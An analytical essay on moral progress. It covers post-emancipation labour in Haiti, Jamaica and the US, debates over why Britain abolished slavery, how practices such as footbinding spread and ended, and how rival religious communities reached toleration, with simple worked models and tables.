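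This comparison has three of the features of a good test. The slaveholders' claim implied a prediction, two systems operated side by side, and anyone could see which way people fled. It also took into account the judgment of the people best placed to judge, who had no say under the law. Punishments for escape could include mutilation, so more people wanted to run than did. The choice of those who fled shows that they preferred free labour to slavery as both then existed, but it doesn't show whether northern employers treated their workers fairly.

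### Measuring free labour after emancipation

Opponents of slavery still had to decide what should replace it, and many had worked out an answer in advance. In 1781, the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet condemned slavery as a violation of rights but feared that sudden abolition would ruin the economy and the slaveholders. He proposed ending it so gradually that most people then being born into slavery would have waited decades for their freedom. Anderson points out that Condorcet wanted women's equal rights recognised immediately.

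In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats what followed emancipation as a series of experiments in which governments, landowners and freed people fought over the terms of work. Her main cases are Haiti, Jamaica and the United States.

In 1791, enslaved people revolted in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, which was the richest slave colony in the Americas. French officials who needed their support proclaimed emancipation two years later. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who came to govern the colony, needed export earnings to pay for its defence, so in 1800 he bound field workers to their plantations under military discipline, in return for a share of the crop. Many wanted their own land instead. After independence in 1804, Haitian governments tried repeatedly to revive plantation labour, most notably with a Rural Code in 1826, but they couldn't enforce it. Haiti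 became largely a country of smallholders who grew food and coffee, and its sugar exports almost disappeared.

In Jamaica, Parliament's act of 1833 turned enslaved people into "apprentices", who had to keep working unpaid for their former owners for most of the week. Protests in the colonies and a renewed campaign in Britain ended apprenticeship in 1838, two years earlier than planned for field workers. Planters then charged rent for the houses and gardens that workers had long used, hoping to keep them on the estates. Workers who managed to acquire small plots founded villages, sold produce at market and did estate work only part of the time. Sugar production fell by about half.

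After the US Civil War, federal officials urged freed people to sign yearly contracts with planters, and several southern states passed laws that punished unemployed people as vagrants. Most freed families did not get the land they asked for, but they refused to return to working in gangs under an overseer. Sharecropping grew out of this stand-off. A family farmed a plot and gave the landowner part of the crop, which gave the family more control over the working day but often trapped them in debt.

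In each place, people disagreed about what the same events meant.

| What happened | How planters and officials tended to see it | How freed people tended to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers left the estates for small plots | Lost labour and lower exports | Independence from a former owner |
| Women left the field gangs | Idleness | Time for their families and safety from overseers |
| Families grew food for themselves and local markets | A retreat from commerce | Protection against hunger and dismissal |
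| Workers resisted long contracts | Unreliability | The right to leave a bad employer |

Planters and colonial officials measured success mainly by the export crop, and by that measure free labour failed in Haiti and did badly in Jamaica. Freed people cared more about who controlled their work, whether they had land, and whether they could keep their families together. They made large gains in these areas during the same years, although land was scarce and the gains were insecure.

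The comparison was a poor test even of free labour's effect on sugar. Haiti went through more than a decade of war and from 1825 had to pay France an enormous indemnity. Jamaican planters lost their tariff advantage after 1846, when Parliament began to open the British market to sugar grown by slaves in Cuba and Brazil. Nobody could tell from the export figures alone how much of the fall emancipation had caused.

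The dispute also changed what people meant by free labour. To many officials it had meant working on the same plantation for wages instead of under the whip. Freed people insisted that it included the power to refuse such work. Anderson argues that their resistance helped shape how others understood freedom and partly corrected racist beliefs about them. In all three countries, she concludes, this resistance led to freer systems of labour than many white abolitionists would have created from their moral arguments alone. Nobody can observe what those abolitionists would have done unopposed, but Condorcet's timetable and the apprenticeship system are reasonable evidence of it.

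On this account, the trial changed the standard people used to judge it. Someone who began by measuring sugar output would have had to learn to measure other things. A defender of a fixed principle could reply that equal consideration of interests always required officials to give freed people's interests as much weight as the planters', so the officials had misapplied an unchanging standard. But officials couldn't work out from the principle alone what those interests were. They could have asked the freed people but mostly didn't, so they found out when people left the estates.

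### Industry, revolution and the timing of abolition

If Britain abolished slavery because it was no longer profitable, the episode may have little to do with moral learning. The historian Eric Williams made the best-known case for this kind of explanation in 1944, arguing that profits from slavery had helped finance British industry, but that the sugar colonies then became less important to the growing industrial economy and lost their political protection. Seymour Drescher replied that Britain abolished the slave trade against its economic interest. David Brion Davis gave an ideological explanation, in which manufacturers condemned slavery as part of a world view that treated free labour, the basis of their own rise, as the proper order of things.

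Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, combine economic interests and values in a simple model. Let *v* be the value a group places on abolition, *s* the income it would lose, *c* the cost of campaigning, and *d* the amount by which its support raises the chance of success. The group campaigns if

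*v* > *s* + *c*/*d*.

Suppose a group of manufacturers values abolition at 6, would lose 1 if it happened, and faces a campaigning cost of 1. If the group's support adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, the right-hand side is 1 + 1/0.1 = 11, which is more than 6, so the group doesn't campaign. If the manufacturers grow richer and better connected, so that their support adds 25 points, the right-hand side falls to 1 + 1/0.25 = 5, and they join even though their values haven't changed. Their joining also lowers the cost of campaigning for others, so a movement can grow quickly even if nobody changes their mind about slavery.

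To test the link with industry, Figueroa and Fouka assigned the 12,124 petitions to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. No yearly record of local industry exists for the period, so they used two substitutes. One combined the extent of coal-bearing rock under a parish with national coal consumption. The other combined the parish's number of fifteenth-century water mills with national industrial output. They compared changes over time within parishes, which removes the influence of local characteristics that stayed the same.

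Petitioning rose about 19 per cent more in the parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and 21 per cent more in parishes with ten old water mills than in those with none. When Figueroa and Fouka allowed for separate trends linked to geography and location, the coal estimate fell by about a third and the mill estimate by about a fifth, but both remained substantial. They also tried to isolate the effect of water power by using river flow and the steepness of the land to predict where mills would stand, which gave an estimate roughly twenty times as large as the ordinary one. They suggest that many old mills stood in richer, more conservative parishes, which would have hidden much of the effect, and that medieval records measure water power imprecisely. All the estimates are positive, but the gap between them leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

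Evidence about individuals makes the connection more convincing. Family historians have identified the occupations of 281 of the 2,348 people who signed a surviving 1806 petition in Manchester. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43 names, and tended to sign early. In 1833, MPs with industrial interests were more likely to favour low compensation for slave owners and better conditions for apprentices. Only one manufacturer among the MPs had links to plantations, compared with 30 per cent of MPs with merchant interests.

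Income from slavery doesn't fully explain who supported abolition, however. Only 7 per cent of MPs with noble titles had links to slave ownership, but titled MPs as a group were less supportive of abolition than the manufacturers. They also used less of the language of fairness and harm in their speeches than the manufacturers did, whatever the subject. Industrialising parishes also sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and the rights of religious minorities. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that industrialisation gave power to people who had little to lose from abolition and already leaned towards it.

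Brown puts more weight on events. He points out that the movement arose when the slave trade was at its height, which is evidence against explaining it by economic decline alone. In his account, the American Revolution created the conditions for the movement. Almost everyone in the empire except the enslaved had benefited from keeping quiet about slavery. During the conflict, American patriots blamed British merchants for it and the British blamed American planters. Once political leaders had divided, the accusation was useful, and a practice that many people already disliked became a political issue.

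Brown also thinks that nearly all the abolitionists had other purposes that mattered to them at least as much as abolition. Thomas Clarkson, the most important campaigner in England, was still in his twenties when the movement began and hoped to make his name by it. Brown thinks such motives explain how people went from disapproving of slavery to doing something about it, and he doesn't regard them as insincere.

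These two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Figueroa and Fouka's method removes the effects of anything that affected all parishes in the same year, so it can't detect the effect of the American Revolution. It helps explain which places and people campaigned. Brown tries to explain why there was a campaign to join in the 1780s. If he is right, industrialisation could have strengthened the movement without making it inevitable.

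It is harder to say whether slavery would have ended anyway. Brown told 80,000 Hours that abolition was "very unlikely" given the state of the world in the eighteenth century, but that nobody can prove or disprove this. He believes that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. That last claim is too strong, since revolutionaries ended slavery in Saint-Domingue four decades before Parliament acted in the British colonies, and some northern American states also acted before Britain.

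Szostak instead emphasises that slavery and serfdom largely disappeared at about the same time in very different countries, which suggests common causes. British pressure could explain part of this pattern, though it less obviously explains the end of serfdom. Economic growth alone is a poor explanation. Stanziani argues in *Bondage* that employers and landlords in Europe, in Russia and around the Indian Ocean relied heavily on bonded workers and restrictive labour laws from the 1600s until about 1850, and that their economies still grew.

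The causes of abolition don't determine whether it was an improvement. People who come to power for economic reasons can still be right about slavery. But if abolition depended on a political quarrel in the 1770s, slavery might have survived in modern industrial economies had events gone differently, and its survival would not have been evidence in its favour.

### An experiment without consent

Enslaved people never agreed to take part in an experiment. Mill required that experiments in living not injure others, so slaveholding would not count as one. Emancipation was only partly based on their consent. In Saint-Domingue, enslaved people won their freedom by force and then lived under labour rules that many of them opposed. Parliament imposed apprenticeship on people who could not vote for it. Brown observes that none of the abolitionists took much interest in what enslaved people wanted,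 and that nearly all expected them to go on working. The £20 million that Parliament paid in compensation, about 5 per cent of Britain's annual output, all went to the owners.

The word "experiment" can also suggest that somebody needed the results. Enslaved people had been running away and rebelling for centuries before officials began comparing sugar figures. Others could have learned much earlier, by listening to them, much of what emancipation showed about the wish for land, family life and independence. The trials were more informative about what nobody yet knew, such as which arrangements freed people would accept when they had some power to bargain.

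The results of emancipation could not by themselves show that owning a person is wrong. Planters had warned that sugar production would fall without slavery, and in Jamaica it did. Abolitionists still did not think Parliament should restore slavery, because they had never thought a larger crop could justify it. They treated the wrongness of slavery as settled and used the results to argue about what should come next. At least one of their moral judgments therefore stayed fixed while their idea of free labour changed.

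Others with access to the same results went back to coercion. Napoleon restored slavery in the French colony of Guadeloupe in 1802, eight years after France had abolished it. British planters replaced some of the workers they had lost with indentured labourers from India, who signed contracts for several years and could go to prison for leaving early. Recruiters often misled them about the terms. Stanziani records in *The Collapse and Resurgence of Bondage* that the system lasted in India until 1916.

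## How practices spread between communities

A practice that works well in one community helps people elsewhere only if it spreads. Researchers often describe this spread as cultural evolution because it involves the same three processes as biological evolution. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir (2018), in *Parallels and promising directions*, identify all three in culture. People pass languages, habits and rules on to the next generation (transmission). These differ within and between communities (variation). Some spread faster, are copied by more people or persist better in competition with others (selection).

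A practice can meet this definition without being good for anyone. People who follow a rule often need others to follow it too, so they have a reason to teach and enforce it whether or not the new followers benefit. A practice can also become common by luck. When a population expands quickly, a few lineages leave far more descendants than the rest, which can look like selection even if those lineages had no advantage. Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir think chance may explain much of the pattern in men's genetic ancestry that others attribute to the success of warlords such as Genghis Khan. A custom could likewise become common because its followers happened to be the first to plant a new crop.

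### What each route rewards

People rarely know exactly why a neighbour is successful, so they also copy habits that have nothing to do with that success. Practices can therefore spread because people associate them with success or rank. Mackie (1996) reports in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that infibulation, a form of female genital cutting, has spread in this way. The Sab of southern Somalia apparently did not practise it at the start of the twentieth century but later adopted it, reportedly to raise their standing by imitating the noble northern clans. In Egypt, Nubians who began to mix with the richer and more numerous Egyptians gave up infibulation for the milder cutting customary there. Copying a higher-status group made things worse for girls in Somalia and somewhat better for girls in Egypt.

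Migration favours practices that people want to live under, at least when they are free to choose where to go. But a family may move for higher wages to a place with worse customs. Coptic Christians who moved from Egypt to Sudan adopted infibulation from their new neighbours.

Traders need strangers to keep their bargains, so trade rewards rules that make people predictable to outsiders, such as standard weights and enforceable contracts. It also rewards any practice that buyers will pay for. In 1609 the missionary João dos Santos reported that a people inland from Mogadishu infibulated, or sewed up, young enslaved women because this raised their price. Mackie notes that infibulation in nineteenth-century Sudan followed slave caravan routes.

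Practices spread more easily by persuasion when someone can defend them in terms the listeners already accept. Norms that appeal to sympathy or fairness have an advantage here. The philosophers Kelly and Davis, quoted in Sauer's *Moral Teleology* (2023), attribute this advantage to a "moral hidden hand". But persuaders also adapt to their listeners. In the seventeenth century, Catholic missionaries in Egypt forbade their converts to practise female genital cutting. Male converts refused to marry uncut women and went back to the Coptic Church, so the Vatican investigated and decided that the operation was justified.

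Conquerors win through numbers, weapons and organisation, and sometimes only through immunity to disease. Smallpox and measles killed vast numbers of Native Americans after Europeans arrived, and the colonists then built societies ranked by race. The Europeans' resistance to smallpox was not evidence that their laws were better. But conquerors can't always change what families do. The Manchus, who conquered China in the seventeenth century, tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 with intimidating penalties and failed completely.

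### Copying against conquest

Suppose that practice X is better for everyone who lives under it. In each generation, 10 per cent of the communities without X copy it. Meanwhile, hostile neighbours conquer 15 per cent of the communities with X and put an end to it there. If *x* is the share of communities with X, the share one generation later is

*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*) − 0.15*x* = 0.10 + 0.75*x*.

If half the communities have X at the start, the share falls to 47.5 per cent after one generation. It keeps falling until gains and losses balance at 10/(10 + 15), or 40 per cent. If the conquest rate is only 2 per cent, the share rises instead and settles at 10/(10 + 2), or about 83 per cent.

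| Generation | Share with X if conquest takes 15% | Share with X if conquest takes 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 54% |
| 2 | 45.6% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 65.7% |
| 10 | 40.6% | 74.0% |
| Long run | 40% | 83.3% |

X is equally good in both columns. In the first column, an observer who assumed the more common practice was better would choose the wrong one and keep choosing it forever.

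The example favours X because communities in it copy at the same rate however few others they can see practising it. Suppose instead that the copying rate is 10 per cent multiplied by the share of communities that already have X. X then settles at 80 per cent of communities if the conquest rate is 2 per cent, but dies out at a conquest rate of 15 per cent. A good practice that is still rare could disappear before most people have heard of it.

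A practice's merit can still affect the rates. If the benefits of X were so obvious that 30 per cent of the communities without it copied it in each generation, X would settle at two-thirds of communities in the original version, even with 15 per cent conquest. But some good practices also make a community easier to conquer. For example, a community that stopped training its boys for war might be a better place to grow up but less able to defend itself.

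### Does selection favour better societies?

Sauer argues that selection among societies nevertheless tends towards moral improvement. People, unlike other animals, move between groups and copy one another on purpose, often because they expect better treatment. They are more likely to stay in, imitate or join societies that make them better off, treat them more equally and give them more freedom. Such societies grow and their rules spread. Each generation also passes on its moral code with small changes, partly random and partly due to people's preference for rules that serve them better. Sauer concludes that human interests help determine which practices survive.

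He does not claim that progress is guaranteed or has a final destination. What a society can become depends on its past, and some societies get stuck with bad arrangements. He also accepts that culture accumulates only because people are conformist, obedient and rather gullible, and that these traits can equally preserve a harmful practice.

Sauer's main historical example comes from Henrich. Church records from 965 mention a group of "Jews and other traders" in the German town of Magdeburg. The emperor later granted them privileges, and the town's rules on administration, guilds and crime developed into Magdeburg Law. Other towns had begun to copy it by 1038, and more than 80 did so over the next few centuries. Under older customs, a man could be held responsible for a murder his son had committed, but Magdeburg Law punished only the murderer. Sauer considers this fairer and a stronger deterrent,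 which would help explain the law's popularity. The towns may also have copied the law in the hope of becoming as prosperous as Magdeburg, adopting the fairer rule as part of it.

The argument depends on at least three conditions: people can leave a society or refuse its practices, they know what life is like elsewhere, and force does not override their choices. For much of history, one or more of these has been missing.

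Slaves, serfs and many wives were not free to leave. Enslaved people who fled to the northern United States made the kind of choice Sauer describes, but slaveholders and the law kept most others from leaving. Slavery and serfdom were too common to be minor exceptions.

People may also lack the information to see that they are worse off. Mackie calls a belief a "belief trap" when people would have to risk too much to test it. When one interviewer asked Sudanese women about urinating after infibulation, they told her it was normal. When she asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes. A woman has no basis for comparison if every woman she knows has had the same operation.

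Conquest shows that force can outweigh free choice in spreading practices. Force also operates within communities. Parents in Somalia could decide to copy a custom of the northern clans without giving their daughters any say in it.

Sauer concedes that for most of human history there was little or no moral progress. He suggests that it starts slowly and speeds up after societies pass certain tipping points, as economic growth did. The three conditions may explain this pattern, because travel, printing and the end of legal bondage made it easier for people to compare societies and move between them. But if they do, the tendency towards improvement depends on conditions that a conqueror or dictator can take away. Sauer's argument is more convincing for societies that meet these conditions than for history as a whole.

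Even if everyone could move freely, people would still choose a society by how it treats them and their families, so this kind of selection can favour a society that treats its members well at the expense of outsiders. For example, eighteenth-century Britain could attract migrants and imitators while enslaved people in the Caribbean grew its sugar.

Still, a defender of fixed values can use this argument. If people from very different communities tend to move towards safety, freedom and fair treatment, they probably want some of the same things. But these shared wants provide only a minimal standard, and it leaves out the interests of anyone who can't move.

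### How footbinding ended

Sauer expects rules that bring no benefit to lose ground over the generations. Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China and then mostly disappeared within one generation. When a girl was about six to eight, her mother usually bent the four smaller toes of each foot under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly, day and night, to make it short and pointed. Perhaps one girl in ten died from it. Mackie traces the custom to the imperial court under the Song dynasty (960–1279) and says it spread from there to lower social classes and outward from the capitals. By 1835, between half and four-fifths of women had bound feet, depending on the place.

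Opponents condemned footbinding long before it ended. Manchu edicts against it failed, including one in 1847, and influential liberal scholars criticised it throughout the nineteenth century with no apparent effect. A principle as simple as not hurting children without good reason would have identified footbinding as wrong, but people lacked a way to stop. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of footbinding was 99 per cent in 1889, still 94 per cent in 1899, and zero in 1919.

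Mackie explains both the persistence and the sudden end of footbinding by treating it as a marriage convention, the kind of trap that Efferson and colleagues later looked for in Sudan. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. They took the idea from the American temperance pledge. A national society followed in 1895, and a Chinese-led one founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also publicised the advantages of natural feet and told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet.

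A simple version of Mackie's model shows why pledges and publicity worked together. Let *n* be the share of families that choose natural feet. Suppose natural feet are worth 3*n* − 1 to a family, because they hinder marriage less as more families accept them, and bound feet are worth *n*, because they confer more distinction when fewer women have them. If everyone binds, each family gets 0. One-third of the families can switch together without loss, since 3 × ⅓ − 1 = 0. But each of them could still do better by going back to binding, so the promise has to be public and breaking it has to damage a family's honour. The other families will follow only when 3*n* − 1 is greater than *n*, which requires more than half of all families to have switched.

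If publicity persuades people to value bound feet half a point less, the tipping point falls to one-quarter, the share at which 3*n* − 1 = *n* − 0.5. The third who have already pledged are then enough to bring everyone else with them.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah puts more weight on national honour. In his talk *How Moral Revolutions Happen*, he recalls his surprise at reading that Chinese scholar-officials gave up footbinding because it stained their country's honour, when he could think of better reasons for not causing little girls intense pain. After Japan defeated China in 1895, many officials came to believe that China had to modernise. One of them, Kang Youwei, urged the emperor in 1898 to ban footbinding, arguing that it produced weak children who could not compete with Europeans and Americans, and that nothing made the Chinese "objects of ridicule so much as footbinding".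 In Appiah's account, once high-status families stopped, the practice lost its attraction for everyone below them.

These two explanations overlap. In a magazine article quoted in *How does repugnance change over time?* (2010), Appiah also credits the pledge societies for creating institutions rather than relying on rhetoric alone. Mackie treats foreign disapproval as part of the campaign. Appiah's account better explains why the educated elite turned against footbinding in the 1890s, and Mackie's better explains how a family could stop without ruining its daughter's prospects.

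It is less clear that the reformers' concern for honour was moral. A reviewer writing for the Carnegie Council objects that Kang cared mainly about China's reputation. Appiah addressed this kind of worry in an interview with Big Think by distinguishing wanting respect from wanting to deserve it. He thinks the officials saw that footbinding was wrong and that the contempt was therefore justified. Kang's memorandum supports the reviewer more than Appiah, although people can use patriotic arguments to persuade a ruler and have other reasons themselves. In The New York Review of Books, the historian David Brion Davis doubts that any single cause explains such changes and points out that Kang's argument about national competition was at least partly new.

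Evidence from villages complicates both accounts. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) reports on 7,314 rural women. In most regions, those with bound feet were no more likely than others to marry into a wealthier family, although in Sichuan they were. Ninety-nine per cent of the women interviewed married, but only 66 per cent of those married by 1949 had ever had their feet bound, so footbinding was clearly not necessary for marriage by then. These findings suggest that many mothers were wrong about what their daughters would gain from the pain of footbinding. They do not refute Mackie, since parents act on what they believe, and many of these women married after the convention had begun to collapse.

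In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates propose a different cause. They argue from 1,800 interviews that footbinding kept young girls still so that they could do handwork the family could sell, and that it died out when factories made this work worthless. They quote a woman whose mother bound her feet at seven, told her that otherwise no family would want her, and then sat her down to spin thread. Her memory fits both the marriage and the labor explanations, because her mother spoke of marriage and put her to work. Gates also found that village women almost never remembered hearing campaigners' arguments. Mackie replied that reformers and elites could still have influenced villages indirectly.

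In the simple model, cheap factory cloth would have the same effect as a successful pamphlet, because both reduce the value of bound feet and lower the tipping point. Honour and pledges probably mattered most in the cities, while the loss of handwork probably mattered most in many villages. If so, families adopted a better practice for several reasons, some of which had little to do with the suffering of girls.

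Mackie predicted that pledges could also help end genital cutting. By 1998, villagers in Malicounda in Senegal had independently invented a similar pledge, and Mackie reports that nearby villages discussed the idea and then devised their own. The mixed communities in Sudan are a reason not to expect the same result everywhere.

### Progress as a story told by the winners

Kang compared China with Europe and America at a time when European powers ruled much of the world. Postcolonial critics argue that such comparisons have never been politically neutral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas McCarthy and others hold that the Enlightenment idea of progress implied that non-Western societies were backward, and so gave empires an excuse to "civilise" them. Samir Amin adds that it also implied that every major historical innovation came from Europe and that poor countries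 were poor because of their own internal failings.

Aníbal Quijano argues that Europe grew rich partly through the unpaid labour of Native American, black and mixed-race people, and through the crops, precious metals and technology it took from the Americas. If he is right, communities that copied European institutions because Europe was rich may have drawn the wrong lesson, because some of the wealth they treated as evidence of good rules came from conquest.

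Sauer denies that his view is a form of Western triumphalism. In his opinion, freedom, well-being and equality are no more Western than mathematics is Arabic, and people had to develop these values somewhere first. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects a value because of where it originated, but a weaker one to Quijano, whose complaint is about how Europe succeeded. It also does not address the possibility that conquest destroyed other good practices before anyone could compare them, so the conquerors' values may be sound but incomplete.

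Amy Allen, a critical theorist, thinks reason is always entangled with power, so progress has to begin with "unlearning", in which people examine how history produced their point of view and become more modest about their moral certainties. Catherine Lu questions whether people need stories of progress at all. She argues that tragic stories can make the powerful recognise their vulnerability and remind the powerless that no tyrant is indestructible.

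The critique gives a strong reason not to treat the spread of a practice as proof of its merit. It is a weaker objection to moral standards as such, since critics of colonialism also rely on a moral standard when they condemn forced labour and racial hierarchy. A practice also does not become wrong because an empire promoted it. Missionaries introduced the pledge against footbinding, but Chinese reformers adopted it for their own reasons, and Chinese girls gained the most from it.

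### Can people outgrow loyalty to their own group?

Other critics doubt that inclusive values can spread very far, whoever promotes them. Evolution may have inclined people to favour their relatives and their own group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* suggests that such tendencies could still influence moral judgments. A stronger view, which Buchanan and Powell call "evo-conservatism", holds that the conditions early humans faced favoured loyalty to kin and tribe, that this loyalty is now fixed in human nature, and that it limits how far people can extend moral concern. Some political conservatives infer from this that projects such as global justice and animal rights are bound to fail.

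If human nature is exclusionary, a principle such as equal consideration of interests might correctly rank societies that nobody could ever build. This does not necessarily follow, however. The bioethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think human nature is exclusionary, but they conclude that people should try to change it with technology.

Buchanan and Powell reject the view that humans evolved to be always hostile to outsiders. They argue that early human groups sometimes traded, intermarried and formed alliances, so evolution would have favoured people who could adapt their attitudes to the circumstances. They add that culture can make people more inclusive through new norms, better reasoning and practice at seeing things from another person's perspective, provided that people are reasonably secure and well off. As evidence, they cite the extension of human rights to all people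 and of moral concern to animals.

The first example is the stronger one. Most people in Western societies still eat meat from factory farms, and a defender of evo-conservatism could attribute this to a fixed limit. But Brown's explanation, that people keep doing what everyone else does, would account for it equally well.

Sauer thinks the debate puts too much weight on feelings. People can treat strangers fairly without loving them if courts, markets and other institutions make cooperation routine. But people have to maintain these institutions. Buchanan and Powell argue that inclusion depends on security. If they are right, war or economic collapse could narrow people's sympathies again within a generation, and the institutions would come under attack when outsiders most needed their protection.

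## How rival communities come to live under shared rules

Integration is the process by which communities with different practices come to live under shared rules or adopt parts of each other's practices. It often starts with contact and conflict. When communities that have to share a country can neither persuade nor conquer each other, or are both worn out, their leaders agree on a truce and then need rules for the disputes it leaves open. People who grow up under those rules get used to them, and some come to think the rules are right. Each of these steps happened somewhere in the history of religious toleration in Europe and its colonies, but in several places the process stopped or reversed.

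### A truce that depended on a king

After Martin Luther's protest of 1517 divided Western Christians, Catholics and most Protestants still agreed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress false ones. In France, Catholics and Calvinist Protestants, known as Huguenots, fought a series of civil wars from the early 1560s. Henri IV, who had led the Huguenots before he became a Catholic in 1593, ended the wars with the Edict of Nantes in 1598.

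Dees (1999), in *Establishing Toleration*, examines why this peace failed. Under the edict, Huguenots could worship in most places where they already had congregations. They had special courts for disputes with Catholics and kept armed garrisons in key towns at the Crown's expense. But neither side wanted the arrangement to last. Both believed that a kingdom with two religions would eventually fall apart, and many on each side thought their salvation depended on belonging to a community that followed the true faith. Henri tried to persuade Protestant nobles to convert, while many Huguenots saw the peace as a chance to recover before winning over more of France. Both sides more or less trusted Henri to punish whoever broke the peace first.

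In 1610 a Catholic fanatic assassinated Henry IV. His Catholic widow ruled on behalf of their young son, the leading Protestant at court left the government, and Huguenots began to fear that Catholics could attack them and go unpunished. Dees models the change as two games. The table simplifies his rankings to a choice between keeping the truce and fighting. A 1 marks the outcome a side liked best, and a 4 marks the one it liked least. The 1615 rankings for Catholics are the ones Huguenots attributed to them.

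| Outcome | Catholics, 1600 | Huguenots, 1600 | Catholics, 1615 | Huguenots, 1615 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the truce | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Only Catholics fight | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Only Huguenots fight | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both fight | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In 1600 Catholics and Huguenots each did better by keeping the truce, whatever the other side did, because the king would punish an attacker. By 1615 Huguenots thought that Catholics would gain by fighting whatever the Huguenots did, so their own best response was to fight too. This second game leads to war, even though both sides still preferred peace to open war. Dees finds it hard to say whether the Huguenots judged the Catholics correctly, because the Huguenots' suspicion helped to make Catholics distrust them.

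Many Huguenots joined a revolt by nobles in 1614, and in 1620 they rebelled after Louis XIII marched an army into the largely Protestant territory of Béarn. By 1629 they had lost the war and their garrisons. They could still worship, but only for as long as the king found it convenient. From 1681 Louis XIV lodged soldiers in Protestant homes with orders to cause havoc until the owners converted, and in 1685 he revoked the Edict of Nantes and outlawed Protestantism.

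### Peace that pays and peace from conviction

The political philosopher John Rawls called a peace like that of 1598 a modus vivendi. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he compares it to a treaty between two states with opposed interests. Each state keeps to the treaty because breaking it would not be to its advantage, but is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if circumstances change.

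In an overlapping consensus, people with opposed doctrines support the same principles of justice, each for moral reasons. Rawls imagines three citizens who all support liberty of conscience. One belongs to a religion that teaches that faith must be free. Another follows Kant or Mill and values autonomy or individuality. The third has no complete philosophy of life but thinks that fair cooperation normally outweighs whatever conflicts with it. Rawls tests for such a consensus by asking whether people would still support the principles if their own side became dominant, and he says that sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would not have.

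A small calculation makes the difference clearer. Suppose each side values victory in a religious war at 10, peace at 5 and defeat at 0, and that fighting costs 2 whoever wins. A side whose chance of victory is *p* can expect 10*p* − 2 from war, so it keeps the truce only while

10*p* − 2 ≤ 5, or *p* ≤ 0.7.

When the sides are evenly matched, the peace looks solid. But if one side's chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, it can expect a payoff of 6 from war, so it attacks. People in an overlapping consensus would keep the peace even if they were certain to win, because they would not count forcing their religion on others as a gain.

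But if a side loses 6 by fighting, it can expect only 4 even when it is certain to win, so a purely selfish peace survives any shift in power. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* makes a similar objection to Rawls, using formal models of democracies that citizens keep stable out of self-interest. A long peace is therefore weak evidence that people believe in its terms. In France, though, disarming the Huguenots had greatly reduced the losses an attacker could expect.

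Rawls also describes how a modus vivendi might turn into an overlapping consensus. People first accept liberal principles reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless strife. Few of them have a religion or philosophy that settles every political question, and most never ask whether the principles follow from it, so there is what Rawls calls "lots of slippage" between the two. Meanwhile, they see that the principles secure their basic rights, so nobody has to fear losing them at the next change of government, and they get used to compromising with one another. If they later notice a conflict between the principles and their religion, they may well adjust the religion.

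Dees thinks the French case counts against this optimism. Twelve years of truce under Henri, and several more after his death, brought no such change. In the fuller version of Dees's model, each side can also choose to value toleration for its own sake, but both prefer the wary truce they already had. Valuing toleration would have meant giving up the fight for religious unity, which they regarded as a duty to God. Better courts or guarantees could not have helped them reach this kind of peace, because neither side wanted it.

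Dees concludes that the rival communities needed a "conversion", a change of values that comes from events as well as argument. The change did not have to be drastic, because people already valued peaceful cooperation. They had to put it well above religious dominance, but they could still hope to convert their neighbours by persuasion.

Rawls claims only that the change can happen, so France does not refute him. Some progress of the kind he describes also took place in French towns where Catholics and Protestants were about equal in number. They often shared out public offices, used the same cemeteries and married one another. Habits of toleration formed there, but the king could still override them.

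### Rules that people could live with

Rulers elsewhere made other bargains, and all of them left somebody out.

| Settlement | Whom it protected | Who remained outside |
|---|---|---|
| Union of Utrecht, Dutch provinces, 1579 | Everyone, in matters of private belief | Groups that wanted to worship openly without permission |
| Edict of Nantes, France, 1598 | Huguenots, in most places where they already worshipped | Huguenots wanting to worship in Paris; other minorities |
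| Peace of Westphalia, Holy Roman Empire, 1648 | Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists | Smaller sects such as the Anabaptists; most Protestants in the Habsburgs' own lands |
| Act Concerning Religion, Maryland, 1649 | Christians who believed in the Trinity | Everyone else, with death as a penalty for denying the Trinity |
| Act of Toleration, England and Wales, 1689 | Protestants who believed in the Trinity | Catholics, Unitarians and non-Christians |
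| First Amendment, United States, 1791 | Everyone, against the federal government | People facing religious laws made by individual states; Native Americans in practice |

In 1555 the rulers of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German territories, agreed that each prince could choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, and that subjects who disagreed could leave. The agreement did not cover Calvinists, and a prince who converted could still try to make his subjects convert too. The Thirty Years War began in 1618 with a revolt of Protestants in Bohemia and drew in much of Europe. The historian Veronica Wedgwood, quoted in the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress?*, thought that people at first found the fighting less shocking than later readers do, because robbery, torture and famine were part of ordinary life. If so, horror alone probably doesn't explain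 why they eventually made peace.

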